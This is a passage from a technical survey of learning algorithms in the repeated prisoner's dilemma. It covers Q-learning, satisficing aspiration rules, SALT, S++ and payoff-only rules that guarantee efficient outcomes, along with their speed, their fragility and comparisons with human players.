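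The algorithm itself uses only the player's own payoffs. With "always cooperate" and "always defect" as its experts, the player doesn't need to see the rival's actions or know either player's payoff table. But the algorithm assumes a very long match, because its guarantees hold in the limit and its phases keep growing. It also assumes that the past eventually stops affecting how the rival plays. This may not be true of a rival that is also learning, so the second guarantee does not in general cover two copies of the algorithm playing each other.

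### How Q-learning works

Q-learning takes later rounds into account in another way. The learner keeps a table with one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of all future payoffs if it takes that action now and then continues as well as it can. After every round it changes a single entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

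Suppose the learning rate α is 0.15, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and the learner's estimate for defecting after mutual defection is 20. Both players defect again, so the learner receives 1 point and is in the same situation as before. If 20 is its highest estimate in that situation, the new estimate is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (1 + 0.9 × 20) = 19.85. Further rounds of mutual defection lower the estimate towards 10, the discounted value of receiving 1 point every round forever.

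The learner occasionally explores by picking an action at random instead of using its estimates. It doesn't need the payoff table or the rival's payoffs. The designer sets the learning rate, the discount factor, the amount of exploration and the starting estimates, all of which affect whether two learners cooperate.

A Q-learner without memory is in the same situation every round, so its highest estimated value for the next round is the same whichever action it takes. The two actions therefore differ only in their immediate payoffs. If the rival cooperates with probability *q*, defection's expected payoff is higher by 1 + *q*, which is also the slope that drives the gradient learner towards defection.

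If the learner remembers the last round, its two actions lead to different situations. Against tit-for-tat, with a discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30, and a single defection followed by steady cooperation is worth 29.3. Cooperation is now better, but only by 0.7, and a learner whose estimates are off by more than that could easily get this wrong.

Memoryless Q-learners still sometimes cooperate because their estimates of each action's value can be out of date. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that a standard Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it just took. While two learners defect, their estimates for defection can fall below their old estimates for cooperation, and both may switch at about the same time. In one pricing game, this kind of cooperation disappeared and prices quickly fell to the competitive level when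 the learners also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken.

### When Q-learners find cooperation

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) reports early experiments on this question. The Q-learners all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but every type had difficulty against another learner, which kept changing its behaviour and had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. The learners that did best remembered more past rounds, stored their estimates in a table instead of a neural network, and explored for longer.

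A much later proof shows how two Q-learners can escape from constant defection. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered self-play between learners that remember one round. In their main example, mutual cooperation pays 3.6 and mutual defection 2, while a lone defector gets 3.8 and a lone cooperator 1.8. The discount factor is 0.6, so endless defection is worth 5 and endless cooperation 9. Without exploration, the escape has three stages:

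- Both players start by defecting, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 5. Their estimate for cooperating in that situation started somewhere between 5 and 6.5 and has not changed, so at some point it becomes the higher of the two.
- Both now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation. They alternate between the two, and the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks towards 6.5.
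- The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started between 6.5 and 9. Once it is the higher one, both players go on cooperating, and their policy is now win-stay, lose-shift.

The escape depends on optimistic starting estimates, which make an untried action look better than a disappointing familiar one. It also depends on the two players sharing one table of estimates, so that they always change policy in the same round. With separate tables, one player would usually switch first, receive 1.8 as a lone cooperator and lower its estimate for cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues name the shared table as the main limitation of their analysis, but they point to simulations in which independent learners still cooperate most of the time.

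They extended the proof to learners that explore a little. With high probability, these learners reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating policy from the second stage, in which they cooperate only every other round. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, cooperation was more likely with less exploration and a lower learning rate, and it never appeared when the learners took the action that seemed worse 20% of the time.

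The payoffs in the example also strongly favor cooperation. A player gets only 0.2 points more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too, while mutual cooperation gives each player 1.6 points more than mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both differences are 2. No discount factor is then high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to sustain cooperation, so the proof does not apply.

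Economists study such learners because cooperation between sellers means high prices for buyers. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published influential simulations in which Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly. The sellers remembered one round, and in the main setting they had a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95. They often learned to charge more than the competitive price, according to Kasberger and colleagues. When one seller cut its price, average prices fell and then gradually recovered, as if the sellers were punishing the cut. Bertrand and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets, in a study of German petrol stations. Pricing software spread there after 2017 and raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

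### Q-learners compared with people

Sellers in a price war can choose among many prices, which makes it hard to tell what policy a seller has learned. Kasberger and colleagues therefore put Q-learners with the same settings as those of Calvano's team into a prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector received 50, a lone cooperator 12 and mutual defectors 25 each, while the reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48. These three rewards are 28%, 60% and 92% of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. With payoffs of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, the figure is 50%.

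For each combination of reward and discount factor, the team trained 1,000 pairs. Training ended when neither learner had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. The team then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. For comparison, they used earlier laboratory experiments and new ones with 240 people, in which the chance of another round matched the discount factor. The table gives the average rates of cooperation, first for the algorithms and then for people:

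| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 19% | 0%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 0.90 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve cases, and significantly more in eight. The comparison is biased in the algorithms' favor, because their figures exclude the whole training period, while the human figures include people's first attempts.

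Much of the algorithms' cooperation was also intermittent and easy to exploit. With a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, about 64% of them had learned the alternating policy from Bertrand's second stage, which cooperates only after both players have defected. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two players using this policy would average 2 points a round. Against a rival that always defected, the learner would average 0.5 and the rival 3, alternating between 5 and 1. People in the most favourable games relied mainly on versions of tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation, which protect them much better against such a rival.

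These rates are fragile. One setting that Kasberger and colleagues varied was exploration, measured by how often, on average, a learner tries each entry in its table purely at random during training. Raising this from 20 times to 1,000 had opposite effects in different games:

| Discount factor and reward | Little exploration | Much exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 40 | 39% | 20% |
| 0.90, 48 | 66% | 81% |
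| 0.95, 32 | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95, 40 | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95, 48 | 60% | 91% |

In the two most favourable games, algorithms that explored a lot cooperated slightly more than people did. But a designer who doesn't know the payoffs in advance can't tell whether more exploration will help or hurt. The learning rate is just as hard to choose. With a discount factor of 0.90 and a reward of 40, raising the learning rate from 0.15 to 0.25 cut cooperation from about 40% to about 20%. Yet lowering it to 0.05 left about 70% of learners always defecting, on average across the four games with the higher rewards and discount factors. Longer memory had no consistent effect.

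Keeping the same partner also helped the learners cooperate. When the researchers rematched them at random within groups of ten, as is usual in experiments with people, cooperation stayed below 10% except in the two most favourable games. The alternating policy disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation relied on permanent retaliation. Much of what the original pairs had learned over millions of rounds seems to have been how to get along with one particular partner.

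### Would selfish learning survive competition?

Selfish learners do so badly together that players might abandon selfish learning. Evolutionary models test this by letting learning rules compete, so that rules with higher average payoffs spread. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) examines one trait, a learner's sensitivity to payoffs. From time to time, a player in the model compares its current payoff with what the other action would have earned against the rival's current action. A highly sensitive player almost always chooses the better action, while an insensitive one chooses almost at random.

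Two players who only toss coins average 2.25 points with the payoffs used here, more than double what two committed defectors get. Now compare a less sensitive learner, which takes a 2-point improvement 88% of the time, with a more sensitive one, which takes it 99% of the time. Working through the model gives these average payoffs for the row player:

| | Rival less sensitive | Rival more sensitive |
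|---|---|---|
| **Less sensitive** | 1.67 | 0.97 |
| **More sensitive** | 1.98 | 1.21 |

Choosing how sensitive to be is another prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better with the more sensitive rule whatever its rival uses, but both do worse if both use it than if neither does. Couto and colleagues found that when sensitivity evolves in a prisoner's dilemma, it often keeps rising without limit. But in the snowdrift game, where cooperating alone is better than mutual defection, it often settled at a moderate level, because an erratic player can sometimes push its rival into doing the cooperating.

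McAvoy and colleagues changed the learner's goal instead of how sharply it responds. Their alternative to selfish learning aims for a high total payoff and a small difference between the two players' payoffs. When the payoffs are close, the learner mostly accepts changes to its policy that raise the total. When they are far apart, it mostly accepts changes that narrow the gap, which protects it from exploitation.

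When paired with a selfish learner, this rule led to mutual cooperation in most runs, even when both players started by always defecting. Payoffs are equal at that starting point, so the fair-minded learner begins to cooperate occasionally to raise the total. It soon tends to find a policy that cooperates more after the rival has cooperated. Cooperating then raises the selfish rival's own payoff, so the rival learns to cooperate too. Unlike algorithms that anticipate the rival's next update, the fair-minded learner needs no model of how the rival learns. But it must know both players' payoffs and be able to work out how a new policy would fare against the rival's current one, which requires far more information than payoff-only feedback provides.

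When players change their learning rules more slowly than their policies, fair-minded learners regularly invade a population of selfish ones. If both change at about the same rate, selfish learning has the advantage, because a fair-minded learner receives lower payoffs at first and needs time to get its rival to cooperate.

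## Can a learner reach cooperation by settling for a good enough payoff?

The learners in the previous section defect because they keep looking for a better payoff. A player can instead stop looking once its payoff is good enough, an approach that the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing. The payoff a player currently regards as good enough is its aspiration level. After every round, a satisficing player does two things:

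1. It repeats its action if the payoff was at least as high as its aspiration level. Otherwise, it picks its next action at random.
2. It moves its aspiration level towards the payoff it has just received:

new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff.

λ lies between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.99, the aspiration level moves 1% of the way toward the latest payoff each round, so a higher λ makes the aspiration level change more slowly.

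The player sees only its own payoffs. It doesn't need to know the payoff table, which of its actions counts as cooperative, or even that it has a rival. It doesn't count rounds or discount later payoffs. It does need a long match and a suitable starting aspiration, and choosing that aspiration requires some idea of the highest payoff in the game.

Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, proved that two players who settle for a good enough payoff cooperate most of the time in the long run. A player whose payoff falls below its aspiration, the level it considers good enough, switches actions with a probability that depends on the size of the shortfall. Aspirations also occasionally shift at random. The proof requires aspirations to change slowly enough and the random shifts to be rare enough.

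### How two players find cooperation

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the outcomes that satisfy both players depend on their aspirations:

| Both aspirations | Outcomes that satisfy both players |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | None |
| Above 1, up to 3 | Mutual cooperation |
| Above 0, up to 1 | Mutual cooperation and mutual defection |
| 0 or below | All four |

Suppose both players start with an aspiration of 5 and λ is 0.99. A lone defector is satisfied with its 5 points and defects again. Its rival received nothing, so it picks at random and soon defects too. Players who always chose at random would average 2.25 points, but because lone defectors repeat their action, the average here is closer to 2. This is below 3, so both aspirations fall, reaching 3 after about 110 rounds.

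From then on, only mutual cooperation satisfies both players. The table shows a possible run that starts with both aspirations at 2.80, with λ set to 0.95 to make the changes easier to see.

| Round | Actions | Payoffs | New aspirations | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2.71, 2.71 | Both pick at random |
| 2 | Only the first defects | 5, 0 | 2.82, 2.57 | The first defects again, the second picks at random |
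| 3 | Both defect | 1, 1 | 2.73, 2.50 | Both pick at random |
| 4 | Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2.75, 2.52 | Both cooperate from now on |

Such a pair takes eight rounds on average to get from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and fewer than one pair in 300 would still be searching after 50 rounds. Each player averages about 1.75 points during the search. Because this is above 1, their aspirations tend to stay in the range where only mutual cooperation satisfies both.

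A lone defector loses its 5 points because its dissatisfied rival tries something else. The effect is much like retaliation, though neither player is trying to punish the other.

Once the players have settled into cooperation, their aspirations climb towards 3. An accidental defection can then restart the search, because a payoff of 5 lifts the defector's aspiration just above 3 and mutual cooperation is no longer good enough. The aspiration soon falls again, and the pair usually returns to cooperation, whereas two copies of tit-for-tat cannot recover like this on their own.

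### Low or fast-falling aspirations

Players with low aspirations settle too early. If both start with an aspiration of 0.5 and choose their first action at random, they end up defecting permanently about three times in four. They cooperate only if both cooperate in the first round. If just one does, it receives 0 and picks at random until it defects, after which both are satisfied with 1 point each. A player with an aspiration of 0 would keep cooperating forever while the other defected.

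Random shifts in aspiration can move a pair out of mutual defection. When a shift lifts one player's aspiration above 1, that player becomes dissatisfied with mutual defection and eventually tries cooperating. Its rival then receives 5, which raises the rival's aspiration as well. Soon neither is satisfied with 1 point, and they search until they find mutual cooperation. A shift can also disturb a cooperating pair, but the search that follows usually leads back to cooperation. This is why the players' starting aspirations don't matter in the long run.

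Aspirations that fall quickly can leave players stuck in mutual defection if they rarely switch after a small disappointment. Suppose the probability of switching is a tenth of the shortfall, and two players with aspirations of 2 are both defecting. If λ is 0.5, their aspirations fall to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and the shortfall shrinks so fast that about two-thirds of such pairs never switch. If λ is 0.99, the shortfall lasts long enough that only about one pair in a billion never switches. Later simulations in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model* also produced cooperation with high probability, as long as the threshold for a satisfactory payoff did not change too fast.

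Cooperation also depends on the payoffs. *Learning aspiration in repeated games* (2005) analyses a related rule in which a player compares its latest payoff with the average of all its past payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who follow that rule cooperate in the limit only if the gain from exploiting a cooperator is modest. A likely reason is that large gains keep aspirations too high. Under the rule in this section, if a lone defector received 9 points instead of 5, players with aspirations above 3 would average 3 points a round, so their aspirations would tend to stay around 3 instead of sinking well below it.

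### More players and more actions

Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, extended the rule to any number of players and actions. This is the version with random choice described above, later known as the S-algorithm. They tested it in a game in which each of *N* players has *M* units of a resource and decides how many to give to the group. A player's reward is

(average contribution − *k* × own contribution) / (*M*(1 − *k*)),

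where *k* is between 1/*N* and 1. Everyone receives 1 if all give everything and 0 if all give nothing. Yet each unit a player gives lowers its own reward, whatever the others do. With two players, one unit each and *k* = 0.6, a lone contributor gets −0.25 and a player who keeps its unit while the other gives gets 1.25, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Stimpson and Goodrich had every player use the S-algorithm and averaged the rewards over 500 games for each setting. Two players with few actions to choose from earned rewards close to those of full cooperation. Rewards fell as the number of actions grew, but remained fairly high.

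Having more actions makes the search harder. Suppose two players can each contribute zero to ten whole units, which gives 121 combinations. While both aspirations are between 0.9 and 1, only the combination in which both give all ten units satisfies both players. If they choose at random and λ is 0.99, their aspirations fall from 1 to 0.9 in about 22 rounds, and they have roughly a 17% chance of finding that combination in that time. If λ is 0.999, they have about 223 rounds and roughly an 84% chance. Players who miss it may still do well, since two who settle on giving nine units each receive 0.9.

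Adding players lowered the average reward more. With ten players and a moderate number of actions, it approached 0.5, half the reward for full cooperation. Players who choose their contributions at random also average 0.5, so the rule had lost most of its advantage over them.

The satisficing learner still did better than Q-learning. *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2008) reports that in the same game with two actions, Q-learners cooperated about 40% of the time in pairs, 35% in groups of three and 20% in groups of ten. Stimpson and Goodrich varied the Q-learners' settings and let them remember the previous round, but neither change made much difference.

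Another learner predicted the others' contributions from past play. In this game, giving a unit lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the others give, so the predictions had no effect on the learner's choices. It chose at random, favouring small contributions to a degree that depended on its settings.

In principle, slower aspirations can make up for larger groups. Crandall and Goodrich (2004), in *Learning ε-Pareto Efficient Solutions With Minimal Knowledge Requirements Using Satisficing*, proved that players using the S-algorithm can reach a nearly efficient outcome with a probability as close to 1 as desired. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for everyone. The proof covers a large class of games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and requires suitable starting aspirations and a high enough λ. But the necessary slowness grows exponentially with the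 number of players. With two actions each, ten players have 1,024 possible combinations of actions instead of four, and by the worst-case formula their aspirations must change nearly 300 times more slowly than those of two players. (Some other payoff-only rules come with proofs for whole groups, provided that everyone follows the same rule.)

### How well does the rule protect its user?

Against a rival that always defects, a satisficing player eventually learns to defect too. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it receives 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so its aspiration sinks towards 0.5 while it picks at random. Once the aspiration falls below 1, only defecting is good enough. A player that starts with an aspiration of 5 and λ at 0.99 needs about 220 rounds to reach that point and loses about 110 points compared with always defecting, while tit-for-tat loses one. A 200-round match would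 end before the satisficing player learned to defect, so it would average 0.5 points per round, half what always defecting earns.

With more than two actions, the player may settle on a small contribution before it tries contributing nothing. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that its probability of learning to contribute nothing is at least

1 − (*M*/(*M* + 1))^*T*,

where *T* is the number of rounds in which contributing nothing is the only satisfactory choice. They also derived a lower limit for *T*, which rises with λ. With ten units, the guaranteed probability is about 60% if λ is 0.99 and more than 99.9% if λ is 0.999. Slower learning thus gives better protection in the end, but the player also loses more before it starts to defend itself.

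The rule also exploits unconditional cooperators. Starting from an aspiration of 5, a satisficing player soon tries defecting against such a rival, receives 5 and goes on defecting forever. The rival then earns nothing, although it could have earned 1 a round in the long run by always defecting. By the third test in the first section, the rule gives its rival no reason to cooperate steadily. A tit-for-tat rival fares better because it defects in the round after the player receives 5, which cuts the player's payoff to 1. The player's aspiration then falls below 3, and the two settle on mutual cooperation.

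A clever rival can also manipulate the aspiration level, a method that Crandall and Goodrich call pumping. They illustrate it with a game in which a satisficing player can guarantee itself at least 2 points by choosing action B:

| | Rival plays a | Rival plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | −9 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the player's aspiration is just below 2 and it keeps choosing B. The rival plays a for a few rounds, and the 3-point payoffs lift the aspiration above 2. The rival then switches to b. B now yields only 2, which is below the aspiration, so the player picks at random. If it picks A, it receives −9, which pulls its aspiration below 2 again, and the rival can repeat the process.

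A slow-moving aspiration limits how much a rival can lower the player's payoff. The aspiration level is a running average of the player's past payoffs, so over a very long match the average aspiration equals the player's average payoff. In this game, a rival that knew the player's aspiration and next action could hold the player's payoff somewhat below 2, but the loss shrank as λ approached 1.

In other games, slow updating is not enough. Crandall and Goodrich added a third action that pays 1.8 or 1. If pumping pushes the aspiration to 1.8 or lower, the player may settle on this action permanently, even though the player could guarantee itself 2. Even a rival that saw only its own payoffs learned to hold the satisficing player below 2 when λ was 0.99, but not when λ was 0.999.

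### Learning where to set the aspiration level

Crandall and Goodrich's first improvement, in 2004, was to occasionally raise a settled player's aspiration to just above the highest payoff it had received. The player then doesn't need a suitable starting aspiration and can adapt if the game changes. In a game with two players and four actions, these players settled on full cooperation 86.6% of the time, on two similar efficient outcomes 8.4% of the time and on an inefficient outcome 5% of the time.

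These shifts use up many rounds, though. In that experiment, each settled player had a 0.1% chance of a shift per round, so one of the two would start a new search about every 500 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, each search would take more than 100 rounds, so the pair would spend roughly a fifth of the match searching.

Aiming for the highest payoff is not always best either. In one later test game, the first player can secure 88 points with one action, but both players would do better with an outcome that gives the first player 100 and the second 75. If both start with an aspiration of 100, the first player's aspiration falls to 88 before the second player's falls to 75. The first player then settles for its safe action, and the pair misses the better outcome.

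Their 2008 algorithm, SALT, therefore learns which aspirations pay. The name stands for "S-algorithm with Learned Trembles", a tremble being a sudden shift in the aspiration level. It works as follows:

1. The player first chooses at random for a while. It notes the highest payoff it receives and estimates its secure payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever its rivals do.
2. It sets its aspiration slightly above the highest payoff and follows the S-algorithm.
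3. From time to time, it shifts its aspiration to a new value. It records the average payoff it earned between one shift and the next, and uses these records to estimate how much each aspiration level tends to earn.
4. At first it tries many different values. Later it favours those that have earned the most, and it shifts less often.
5. If the new value is no higher than its secure payoff, it plays its safe action until the next shift, whatever payoffs it receives in the meantime.

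In the prisoner's dilemma, the secure payoff is 1 and the safe action is to defect. A rival can no longer manipulate the player's aspiration while the player is defecting. If higher aspirations keep leading to exploitation, their recorded average payoffs fall below 1, and the player increasingly chooses the safe aspiration instead.

Crandall and Goodrich proved that this makes SALT safe in every repeated game with a fixed payoff table. Whatever the rivals do, its long-run average payoff is very likely to be at least close to its secure payoff. The proof assumes that the player never stops shifting, that its estimates correctly mark exploited aspirations as bad, and that it eventually almost always picks the value with the best estimate. The proof doesn't limit losses in a short match. The guarantee is also modest in the prisoner's dilemma, where the secure payoff is 1 point a round, the same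 as for mutual defection.

The evidence that SALT players cooperate with each other comes from simulations of up to 800,000 rounds, not from a proof. In the contribution game with three players, SALT reached nearly full cooperation and kept it up as the number of actions grew. The plain S-algorithm earned only about 0.85 with three actions, because players spent different numbers of rounds estimating the highest payoff and their aspirations began to fall at different times. With more players, however, SALT's rewards dropped sharply at its usual settings. They dropped less when SALT took longer to decide which aspirations were best.

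SALT also fared well in a simulated population that began with equal shares of five learning algorithms. Pairs of players met for matches of 200,000 rounds, and algorithms with higher payoffs spread. After 1,000 generations of the prisoner's dilemma, 84% of the population used the S-algorithm and 16% used SALT. Q-learning and two other learners had all but disappeared. SALT did slightly worse than the simpler rule because its occasional shifts interrupt cooperation. When Crandall and Goodrich left the S-algorithm out, SALT took over the whole population. (Crandall and colleagues later tested satisficing rules against their own algorithm, R-lopars.)

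### Satisficing with whole strategies

All these players search among single actions, and the search takes far longer than most people would be willing to play. A later algorithm, S++, searches among complete strategies instead, much as de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm does with its experts. Some of these strategies try to lead the rival towards a particular outcome, and others adapt to what the rival does. S++ uses an aspiration level and several models of the rival to narrow the list, then chooses from the strategies that remain.

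S++ needs much more information than the simple rule. It has to see the rival's actions to build its models, and it needs both players' payoff tables to work out which outcomes to aim for. It also starts with ready-made strategies, so it doesn't have to discover reciprocity by chance.

S++ learns much faster than the simple satisficing rule. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) compared eight algorithms in self-play, using a prisoner's dilemma with one-fifth of the payoffs used here (5, 3, 1 and 0). Only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. Converted to the payoffs used here, the simple satisficing rule was still averaging between 2 and 2.25 points after 100 rounds, roughly as expected while aspirations are falling towards 3.

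The same team had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, play four games for 50 to 57 rounds each. Their partners included other people, S++ and an older learning algorithm that predicts the rival's next action from the previous round and usually plays the best response. Participants didn't know how long a game would last or whether their partner was human. They saw both players' payoffs and, after each round, what the partner had done. They earned $5 to $15 depending on their results.

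In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of S++ earned clearly more than two people did. Their payoffs rose over time as they learned to cooperate, while pairs of people often failed to find a compromise. S++ took longer in Chicken, where each player does best if the other gives way. It spent the early rounds playing to force its partner to yield, and two copies sometimes hadn't reached the fair outcome by round 50.

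S++ earned about as much overall with human partners as people did with each other, so its success in self-play did not carry over to playing with people. The older algorithm earned less with people than S++ or other people did. These comparisons measure payoffs rather than rates of cooperation, and a player can also raise its payoff by exploiting its partner.

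## Can cooperation be guaranteed when every player sees only its own payoff?

The proofs for the satisficing rules either cover only two players or depend on suitable starting aspirations. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, proposed a payoff-only rule whose guarantee covers any number of players and actions, holds from any starting point and applies to nearly every game with a fixed payoff table.

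Their main application was a wind farm. Each turbine slows the wind for those behind it in ways engineers cannot model well, and no turbine's controller receives the others' settings. If each turbine's payoff is the power it produces, the owner wants the settings that maximize total payoff, even if some turbines then produce less than they could.

### Benchmarks and moods

Each player keeps a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, which is either content or discontent. The rule requires payoffs of at least 0 and less than 1. Dividing the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 6 gives 5/6, 1/2, 1/6 and 0. In every round:

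1. A content player repeats its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^*c*. Otherwise it experiments with a different action. Here ε is a small number, and *c* is a constant no smaller than the number of players.
2. A discontent player picks one of its actions at random.
3. If a content player repeated its benchmark action and received its benchmark payoff again, nothing changes.
4. In every other case, the player takes its latest action and payoff as its new benchmarks. It is then content with probability ε^(1 − payoff) and discontent otherwise.

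With ε = 0.01 and *c* = 2, a content player experiments about once in 10,000 rounds. A player that receives a new payoff becomes content with it 46% of the time if the payoff is 5/6, 10% if it is 1/2, 2% if it is 1/6 and 1% if it is 0. The player may become discontent even when its payoff rises, unlike a player with an aspiration level.

The player observes only its own actions and payoffs. Its designer must know upper limits on the payoffs and the number of players. The rule doesn't count rounds or discount later payoffs, but its guarantee applies to the very long run.

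### What the theorem guarantees

If every player follows the rule, a small enough ε can bring the long-run share of rounds with the highest total payoff as close to 100% as desired. The outcome with the highest total doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, but its total of 6 points is higher than the 5 from one-sided defection and the 2 from mutual defection.

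The rule does not account for how the players share the total. If a lone defector received 7 points instead of 5, one-sided defection would have the highest total, and the rule would lead one player to exploit the other in almost every round.

The theorem also requires the game to be interdependent. Whatever everyone is currently doing, any group that leaves out at least one player must be able to change the payoff of someone outside it by changing its own actions. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. The only such groups are the two individual players, and when either one switches actions, the other's payoff moves between 3 and 0 if the other is cooperating, or between 5 and 1 if the other is defecting.

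Marden and colleagues give an example of a game that fails:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 1/4, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 |

The highest total payoff is 1, when both players choose B. But the column player cannot affect the row player's payoff, so it cannot get a row player that is content with A to switch. The row player settles on A because A gives it a higher payoff, and the total is then 3/4.

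### Why mutual cooperation wins

Suppose two players have settled on mutual cooperation and one of them experiments with defection. Its rival's payoff drops from 1/2 to 0, so the rival almost certainly becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. This changes the first player's payoff too, and soon both are choosing at random. One experiment is enough to end any other settled outcome in the same way.

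The search ends when both players become content with the same outcome. The chance that both accept the payoffs they have just received is ε^(1 − first payoff) × ε^(1 − second payoff), so it depends on the sum of the two exponents:

| Outcome | Payoffs divided by 6 | Sum of (1 − payoff) | Chance that both accept if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| One defects | 0.83, 0 | 1.17 | 0.46% |
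| Both defect | 0.17, 0.17 | 1.67 | 0.05% |

A lone defector readily accepts its payoff, but a lone cooperator almost never does. The outcome with the highest total payoff has the lowest sum, and its advantage grows without limit as ε shrinks.

To turn this into a proof, Marden and colleagues add up the exponents of ε for the events that lead from one state to another. An experiment has exponent *c*, and accepting a payoff has exponent 1 minus that payoff. For each settled outcome, they find the set of routes leading to it from everywhere else with the smallest total. With *c* = 2, the experiments needed to leave the other three settled outcomes contribute 6, and accepting the new payoffs adds the rest. The totals are 7 for mutual cooperation, 7.17 for either one-sided outcome and 7.67 for mutual defection. A search by both players has a total of 8, because all four settled outcomes have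 to end first. A general theorem about random processes with rare disturbances then implies that the players spend nearly all their time in the state with the lowest total, which here is mutual cooperation.

### How long it takes

The theorem doesn't specify how small ε must be, and in the prisoner's dilemma even 0.01 is not small enough to make cooperation reliable. Working through the rule with ε = 0.01 and *c* = 2 shows that two players stay settled for about 5,000 rounds at a time, with searches of roughly 120 rounds in between. They spend about 48% of all rounds settled on mutual cooperation and 44% on one-sided defection. Each averages about 2.7 points per round on the usual scale, compared with 2.25 for choosing at random.

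The players spend so much time in one-sided defection because its sum in the table is only 1/6 higher than that of mutual cooperation, and because either player can be the defector. For small ε, they spend about 2ε^(1/6) times as long in it as in cooperation. To cooperate 90% of the time, they need an ε of about 3 in 100 million. At that ε, if both start out discontent, their first search takes around 40 million rounds. One pair in ten first settles on one-sided defection and stays there for nearly 600 trillion rounds on average.

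Menon and Baras (2013), in *Convergence Guarantees for a Decentralized Algorithm Achieving Pareto Optimality*, objected that with a fixed ε the players never converge on the best outcome, because they keep leaving it, and that with a small ε they may take too long to reach it. They solve the first problem by reducing ε during play, but slowly enough that the sum of ε^*c* over all rounds is infinite. The players then never stop experimenting, and the probability that they choose the best outcome in a given round tends to 1.

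The rule is still slow. If *c* is just above 2, ε can shrink roughly as 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds played, so it would take about a quadrillion rounds to fall to 3 in 100 million.

Adding players makes the wait even longer. Since *c* must be at least the number of players, each of ten players with ε = 0.01 would experiment at most once in 10²⁰ rounds. *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (Gaveau, Le Martret and Assaad, 2017) estimates waiting times in a game where players choose among resources such as radio channels. A player receives 1 if nobody else picks the same resource and 0 otherwise. The paper uses an approximation because the full model has 373,248 states with just three players and three resources. The estimated time to reach the best outcome grew exponentially with the number of players, and the share of time spent there shrank exponentially. This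 happened even though the game isn't a social dilemma, since no player gains by leaving the best outcome.

Random variation in payoffs causes a different problem, because a content player reacts to any departure from its benchmark payoff, however small. Suppose two players have settled on mutual cooperation and a measurement error changes one player's payoff from 3 to 3.01. With ε = 0.01, that player becomes discontent about 90% of the time, although its rival has not changed its action. If such errors occur in most rounds, the players almost never stay settled.

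Marden, Young and colleagues (2009) had already designed a payoff-only rule that copes with noisy payoffs in *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games*. The rule leads players to a Nash equilibrium in games where they can always reach one by improving their own payoffs, one player at a time. The prisoner's dilemma is one of these games, but its only equilibrium is mutual defection, so the rule leads players to defect.

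### When one player breaks the rule

An engineer can install the same rule in every turbine, but independent players may each choose their own. In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) studied what happens when all players but one follow the rule.

A permanent defector gains nothing in the long run if ε is small. The follower receives 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it settles on defecting, and the defector gets 1 point a round instead of 3. The follower is much less protected when ε is larger. At ε = 0.01, it first searches for about 63 rounds, during which the defector averages 3 points. Later it still spends nearly a third of its time content with cooperating. Overall, the defector averages about 2.3 points and the follower 0.7, but the defector would have earned more by following the rule.

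A player that always cooperates fares worse. The follower receives 3 for cooperating with it and 5 for defecting, so for small ε the follower settles on defecting and the cooperator gets nothing. This rule, like the satisficing rule, therefore gives a rival no reason to cooperate steadily. Against a player that acts at random, the follower's payoff keeps changing, so it stays discontent almost all the time and also acts at random.

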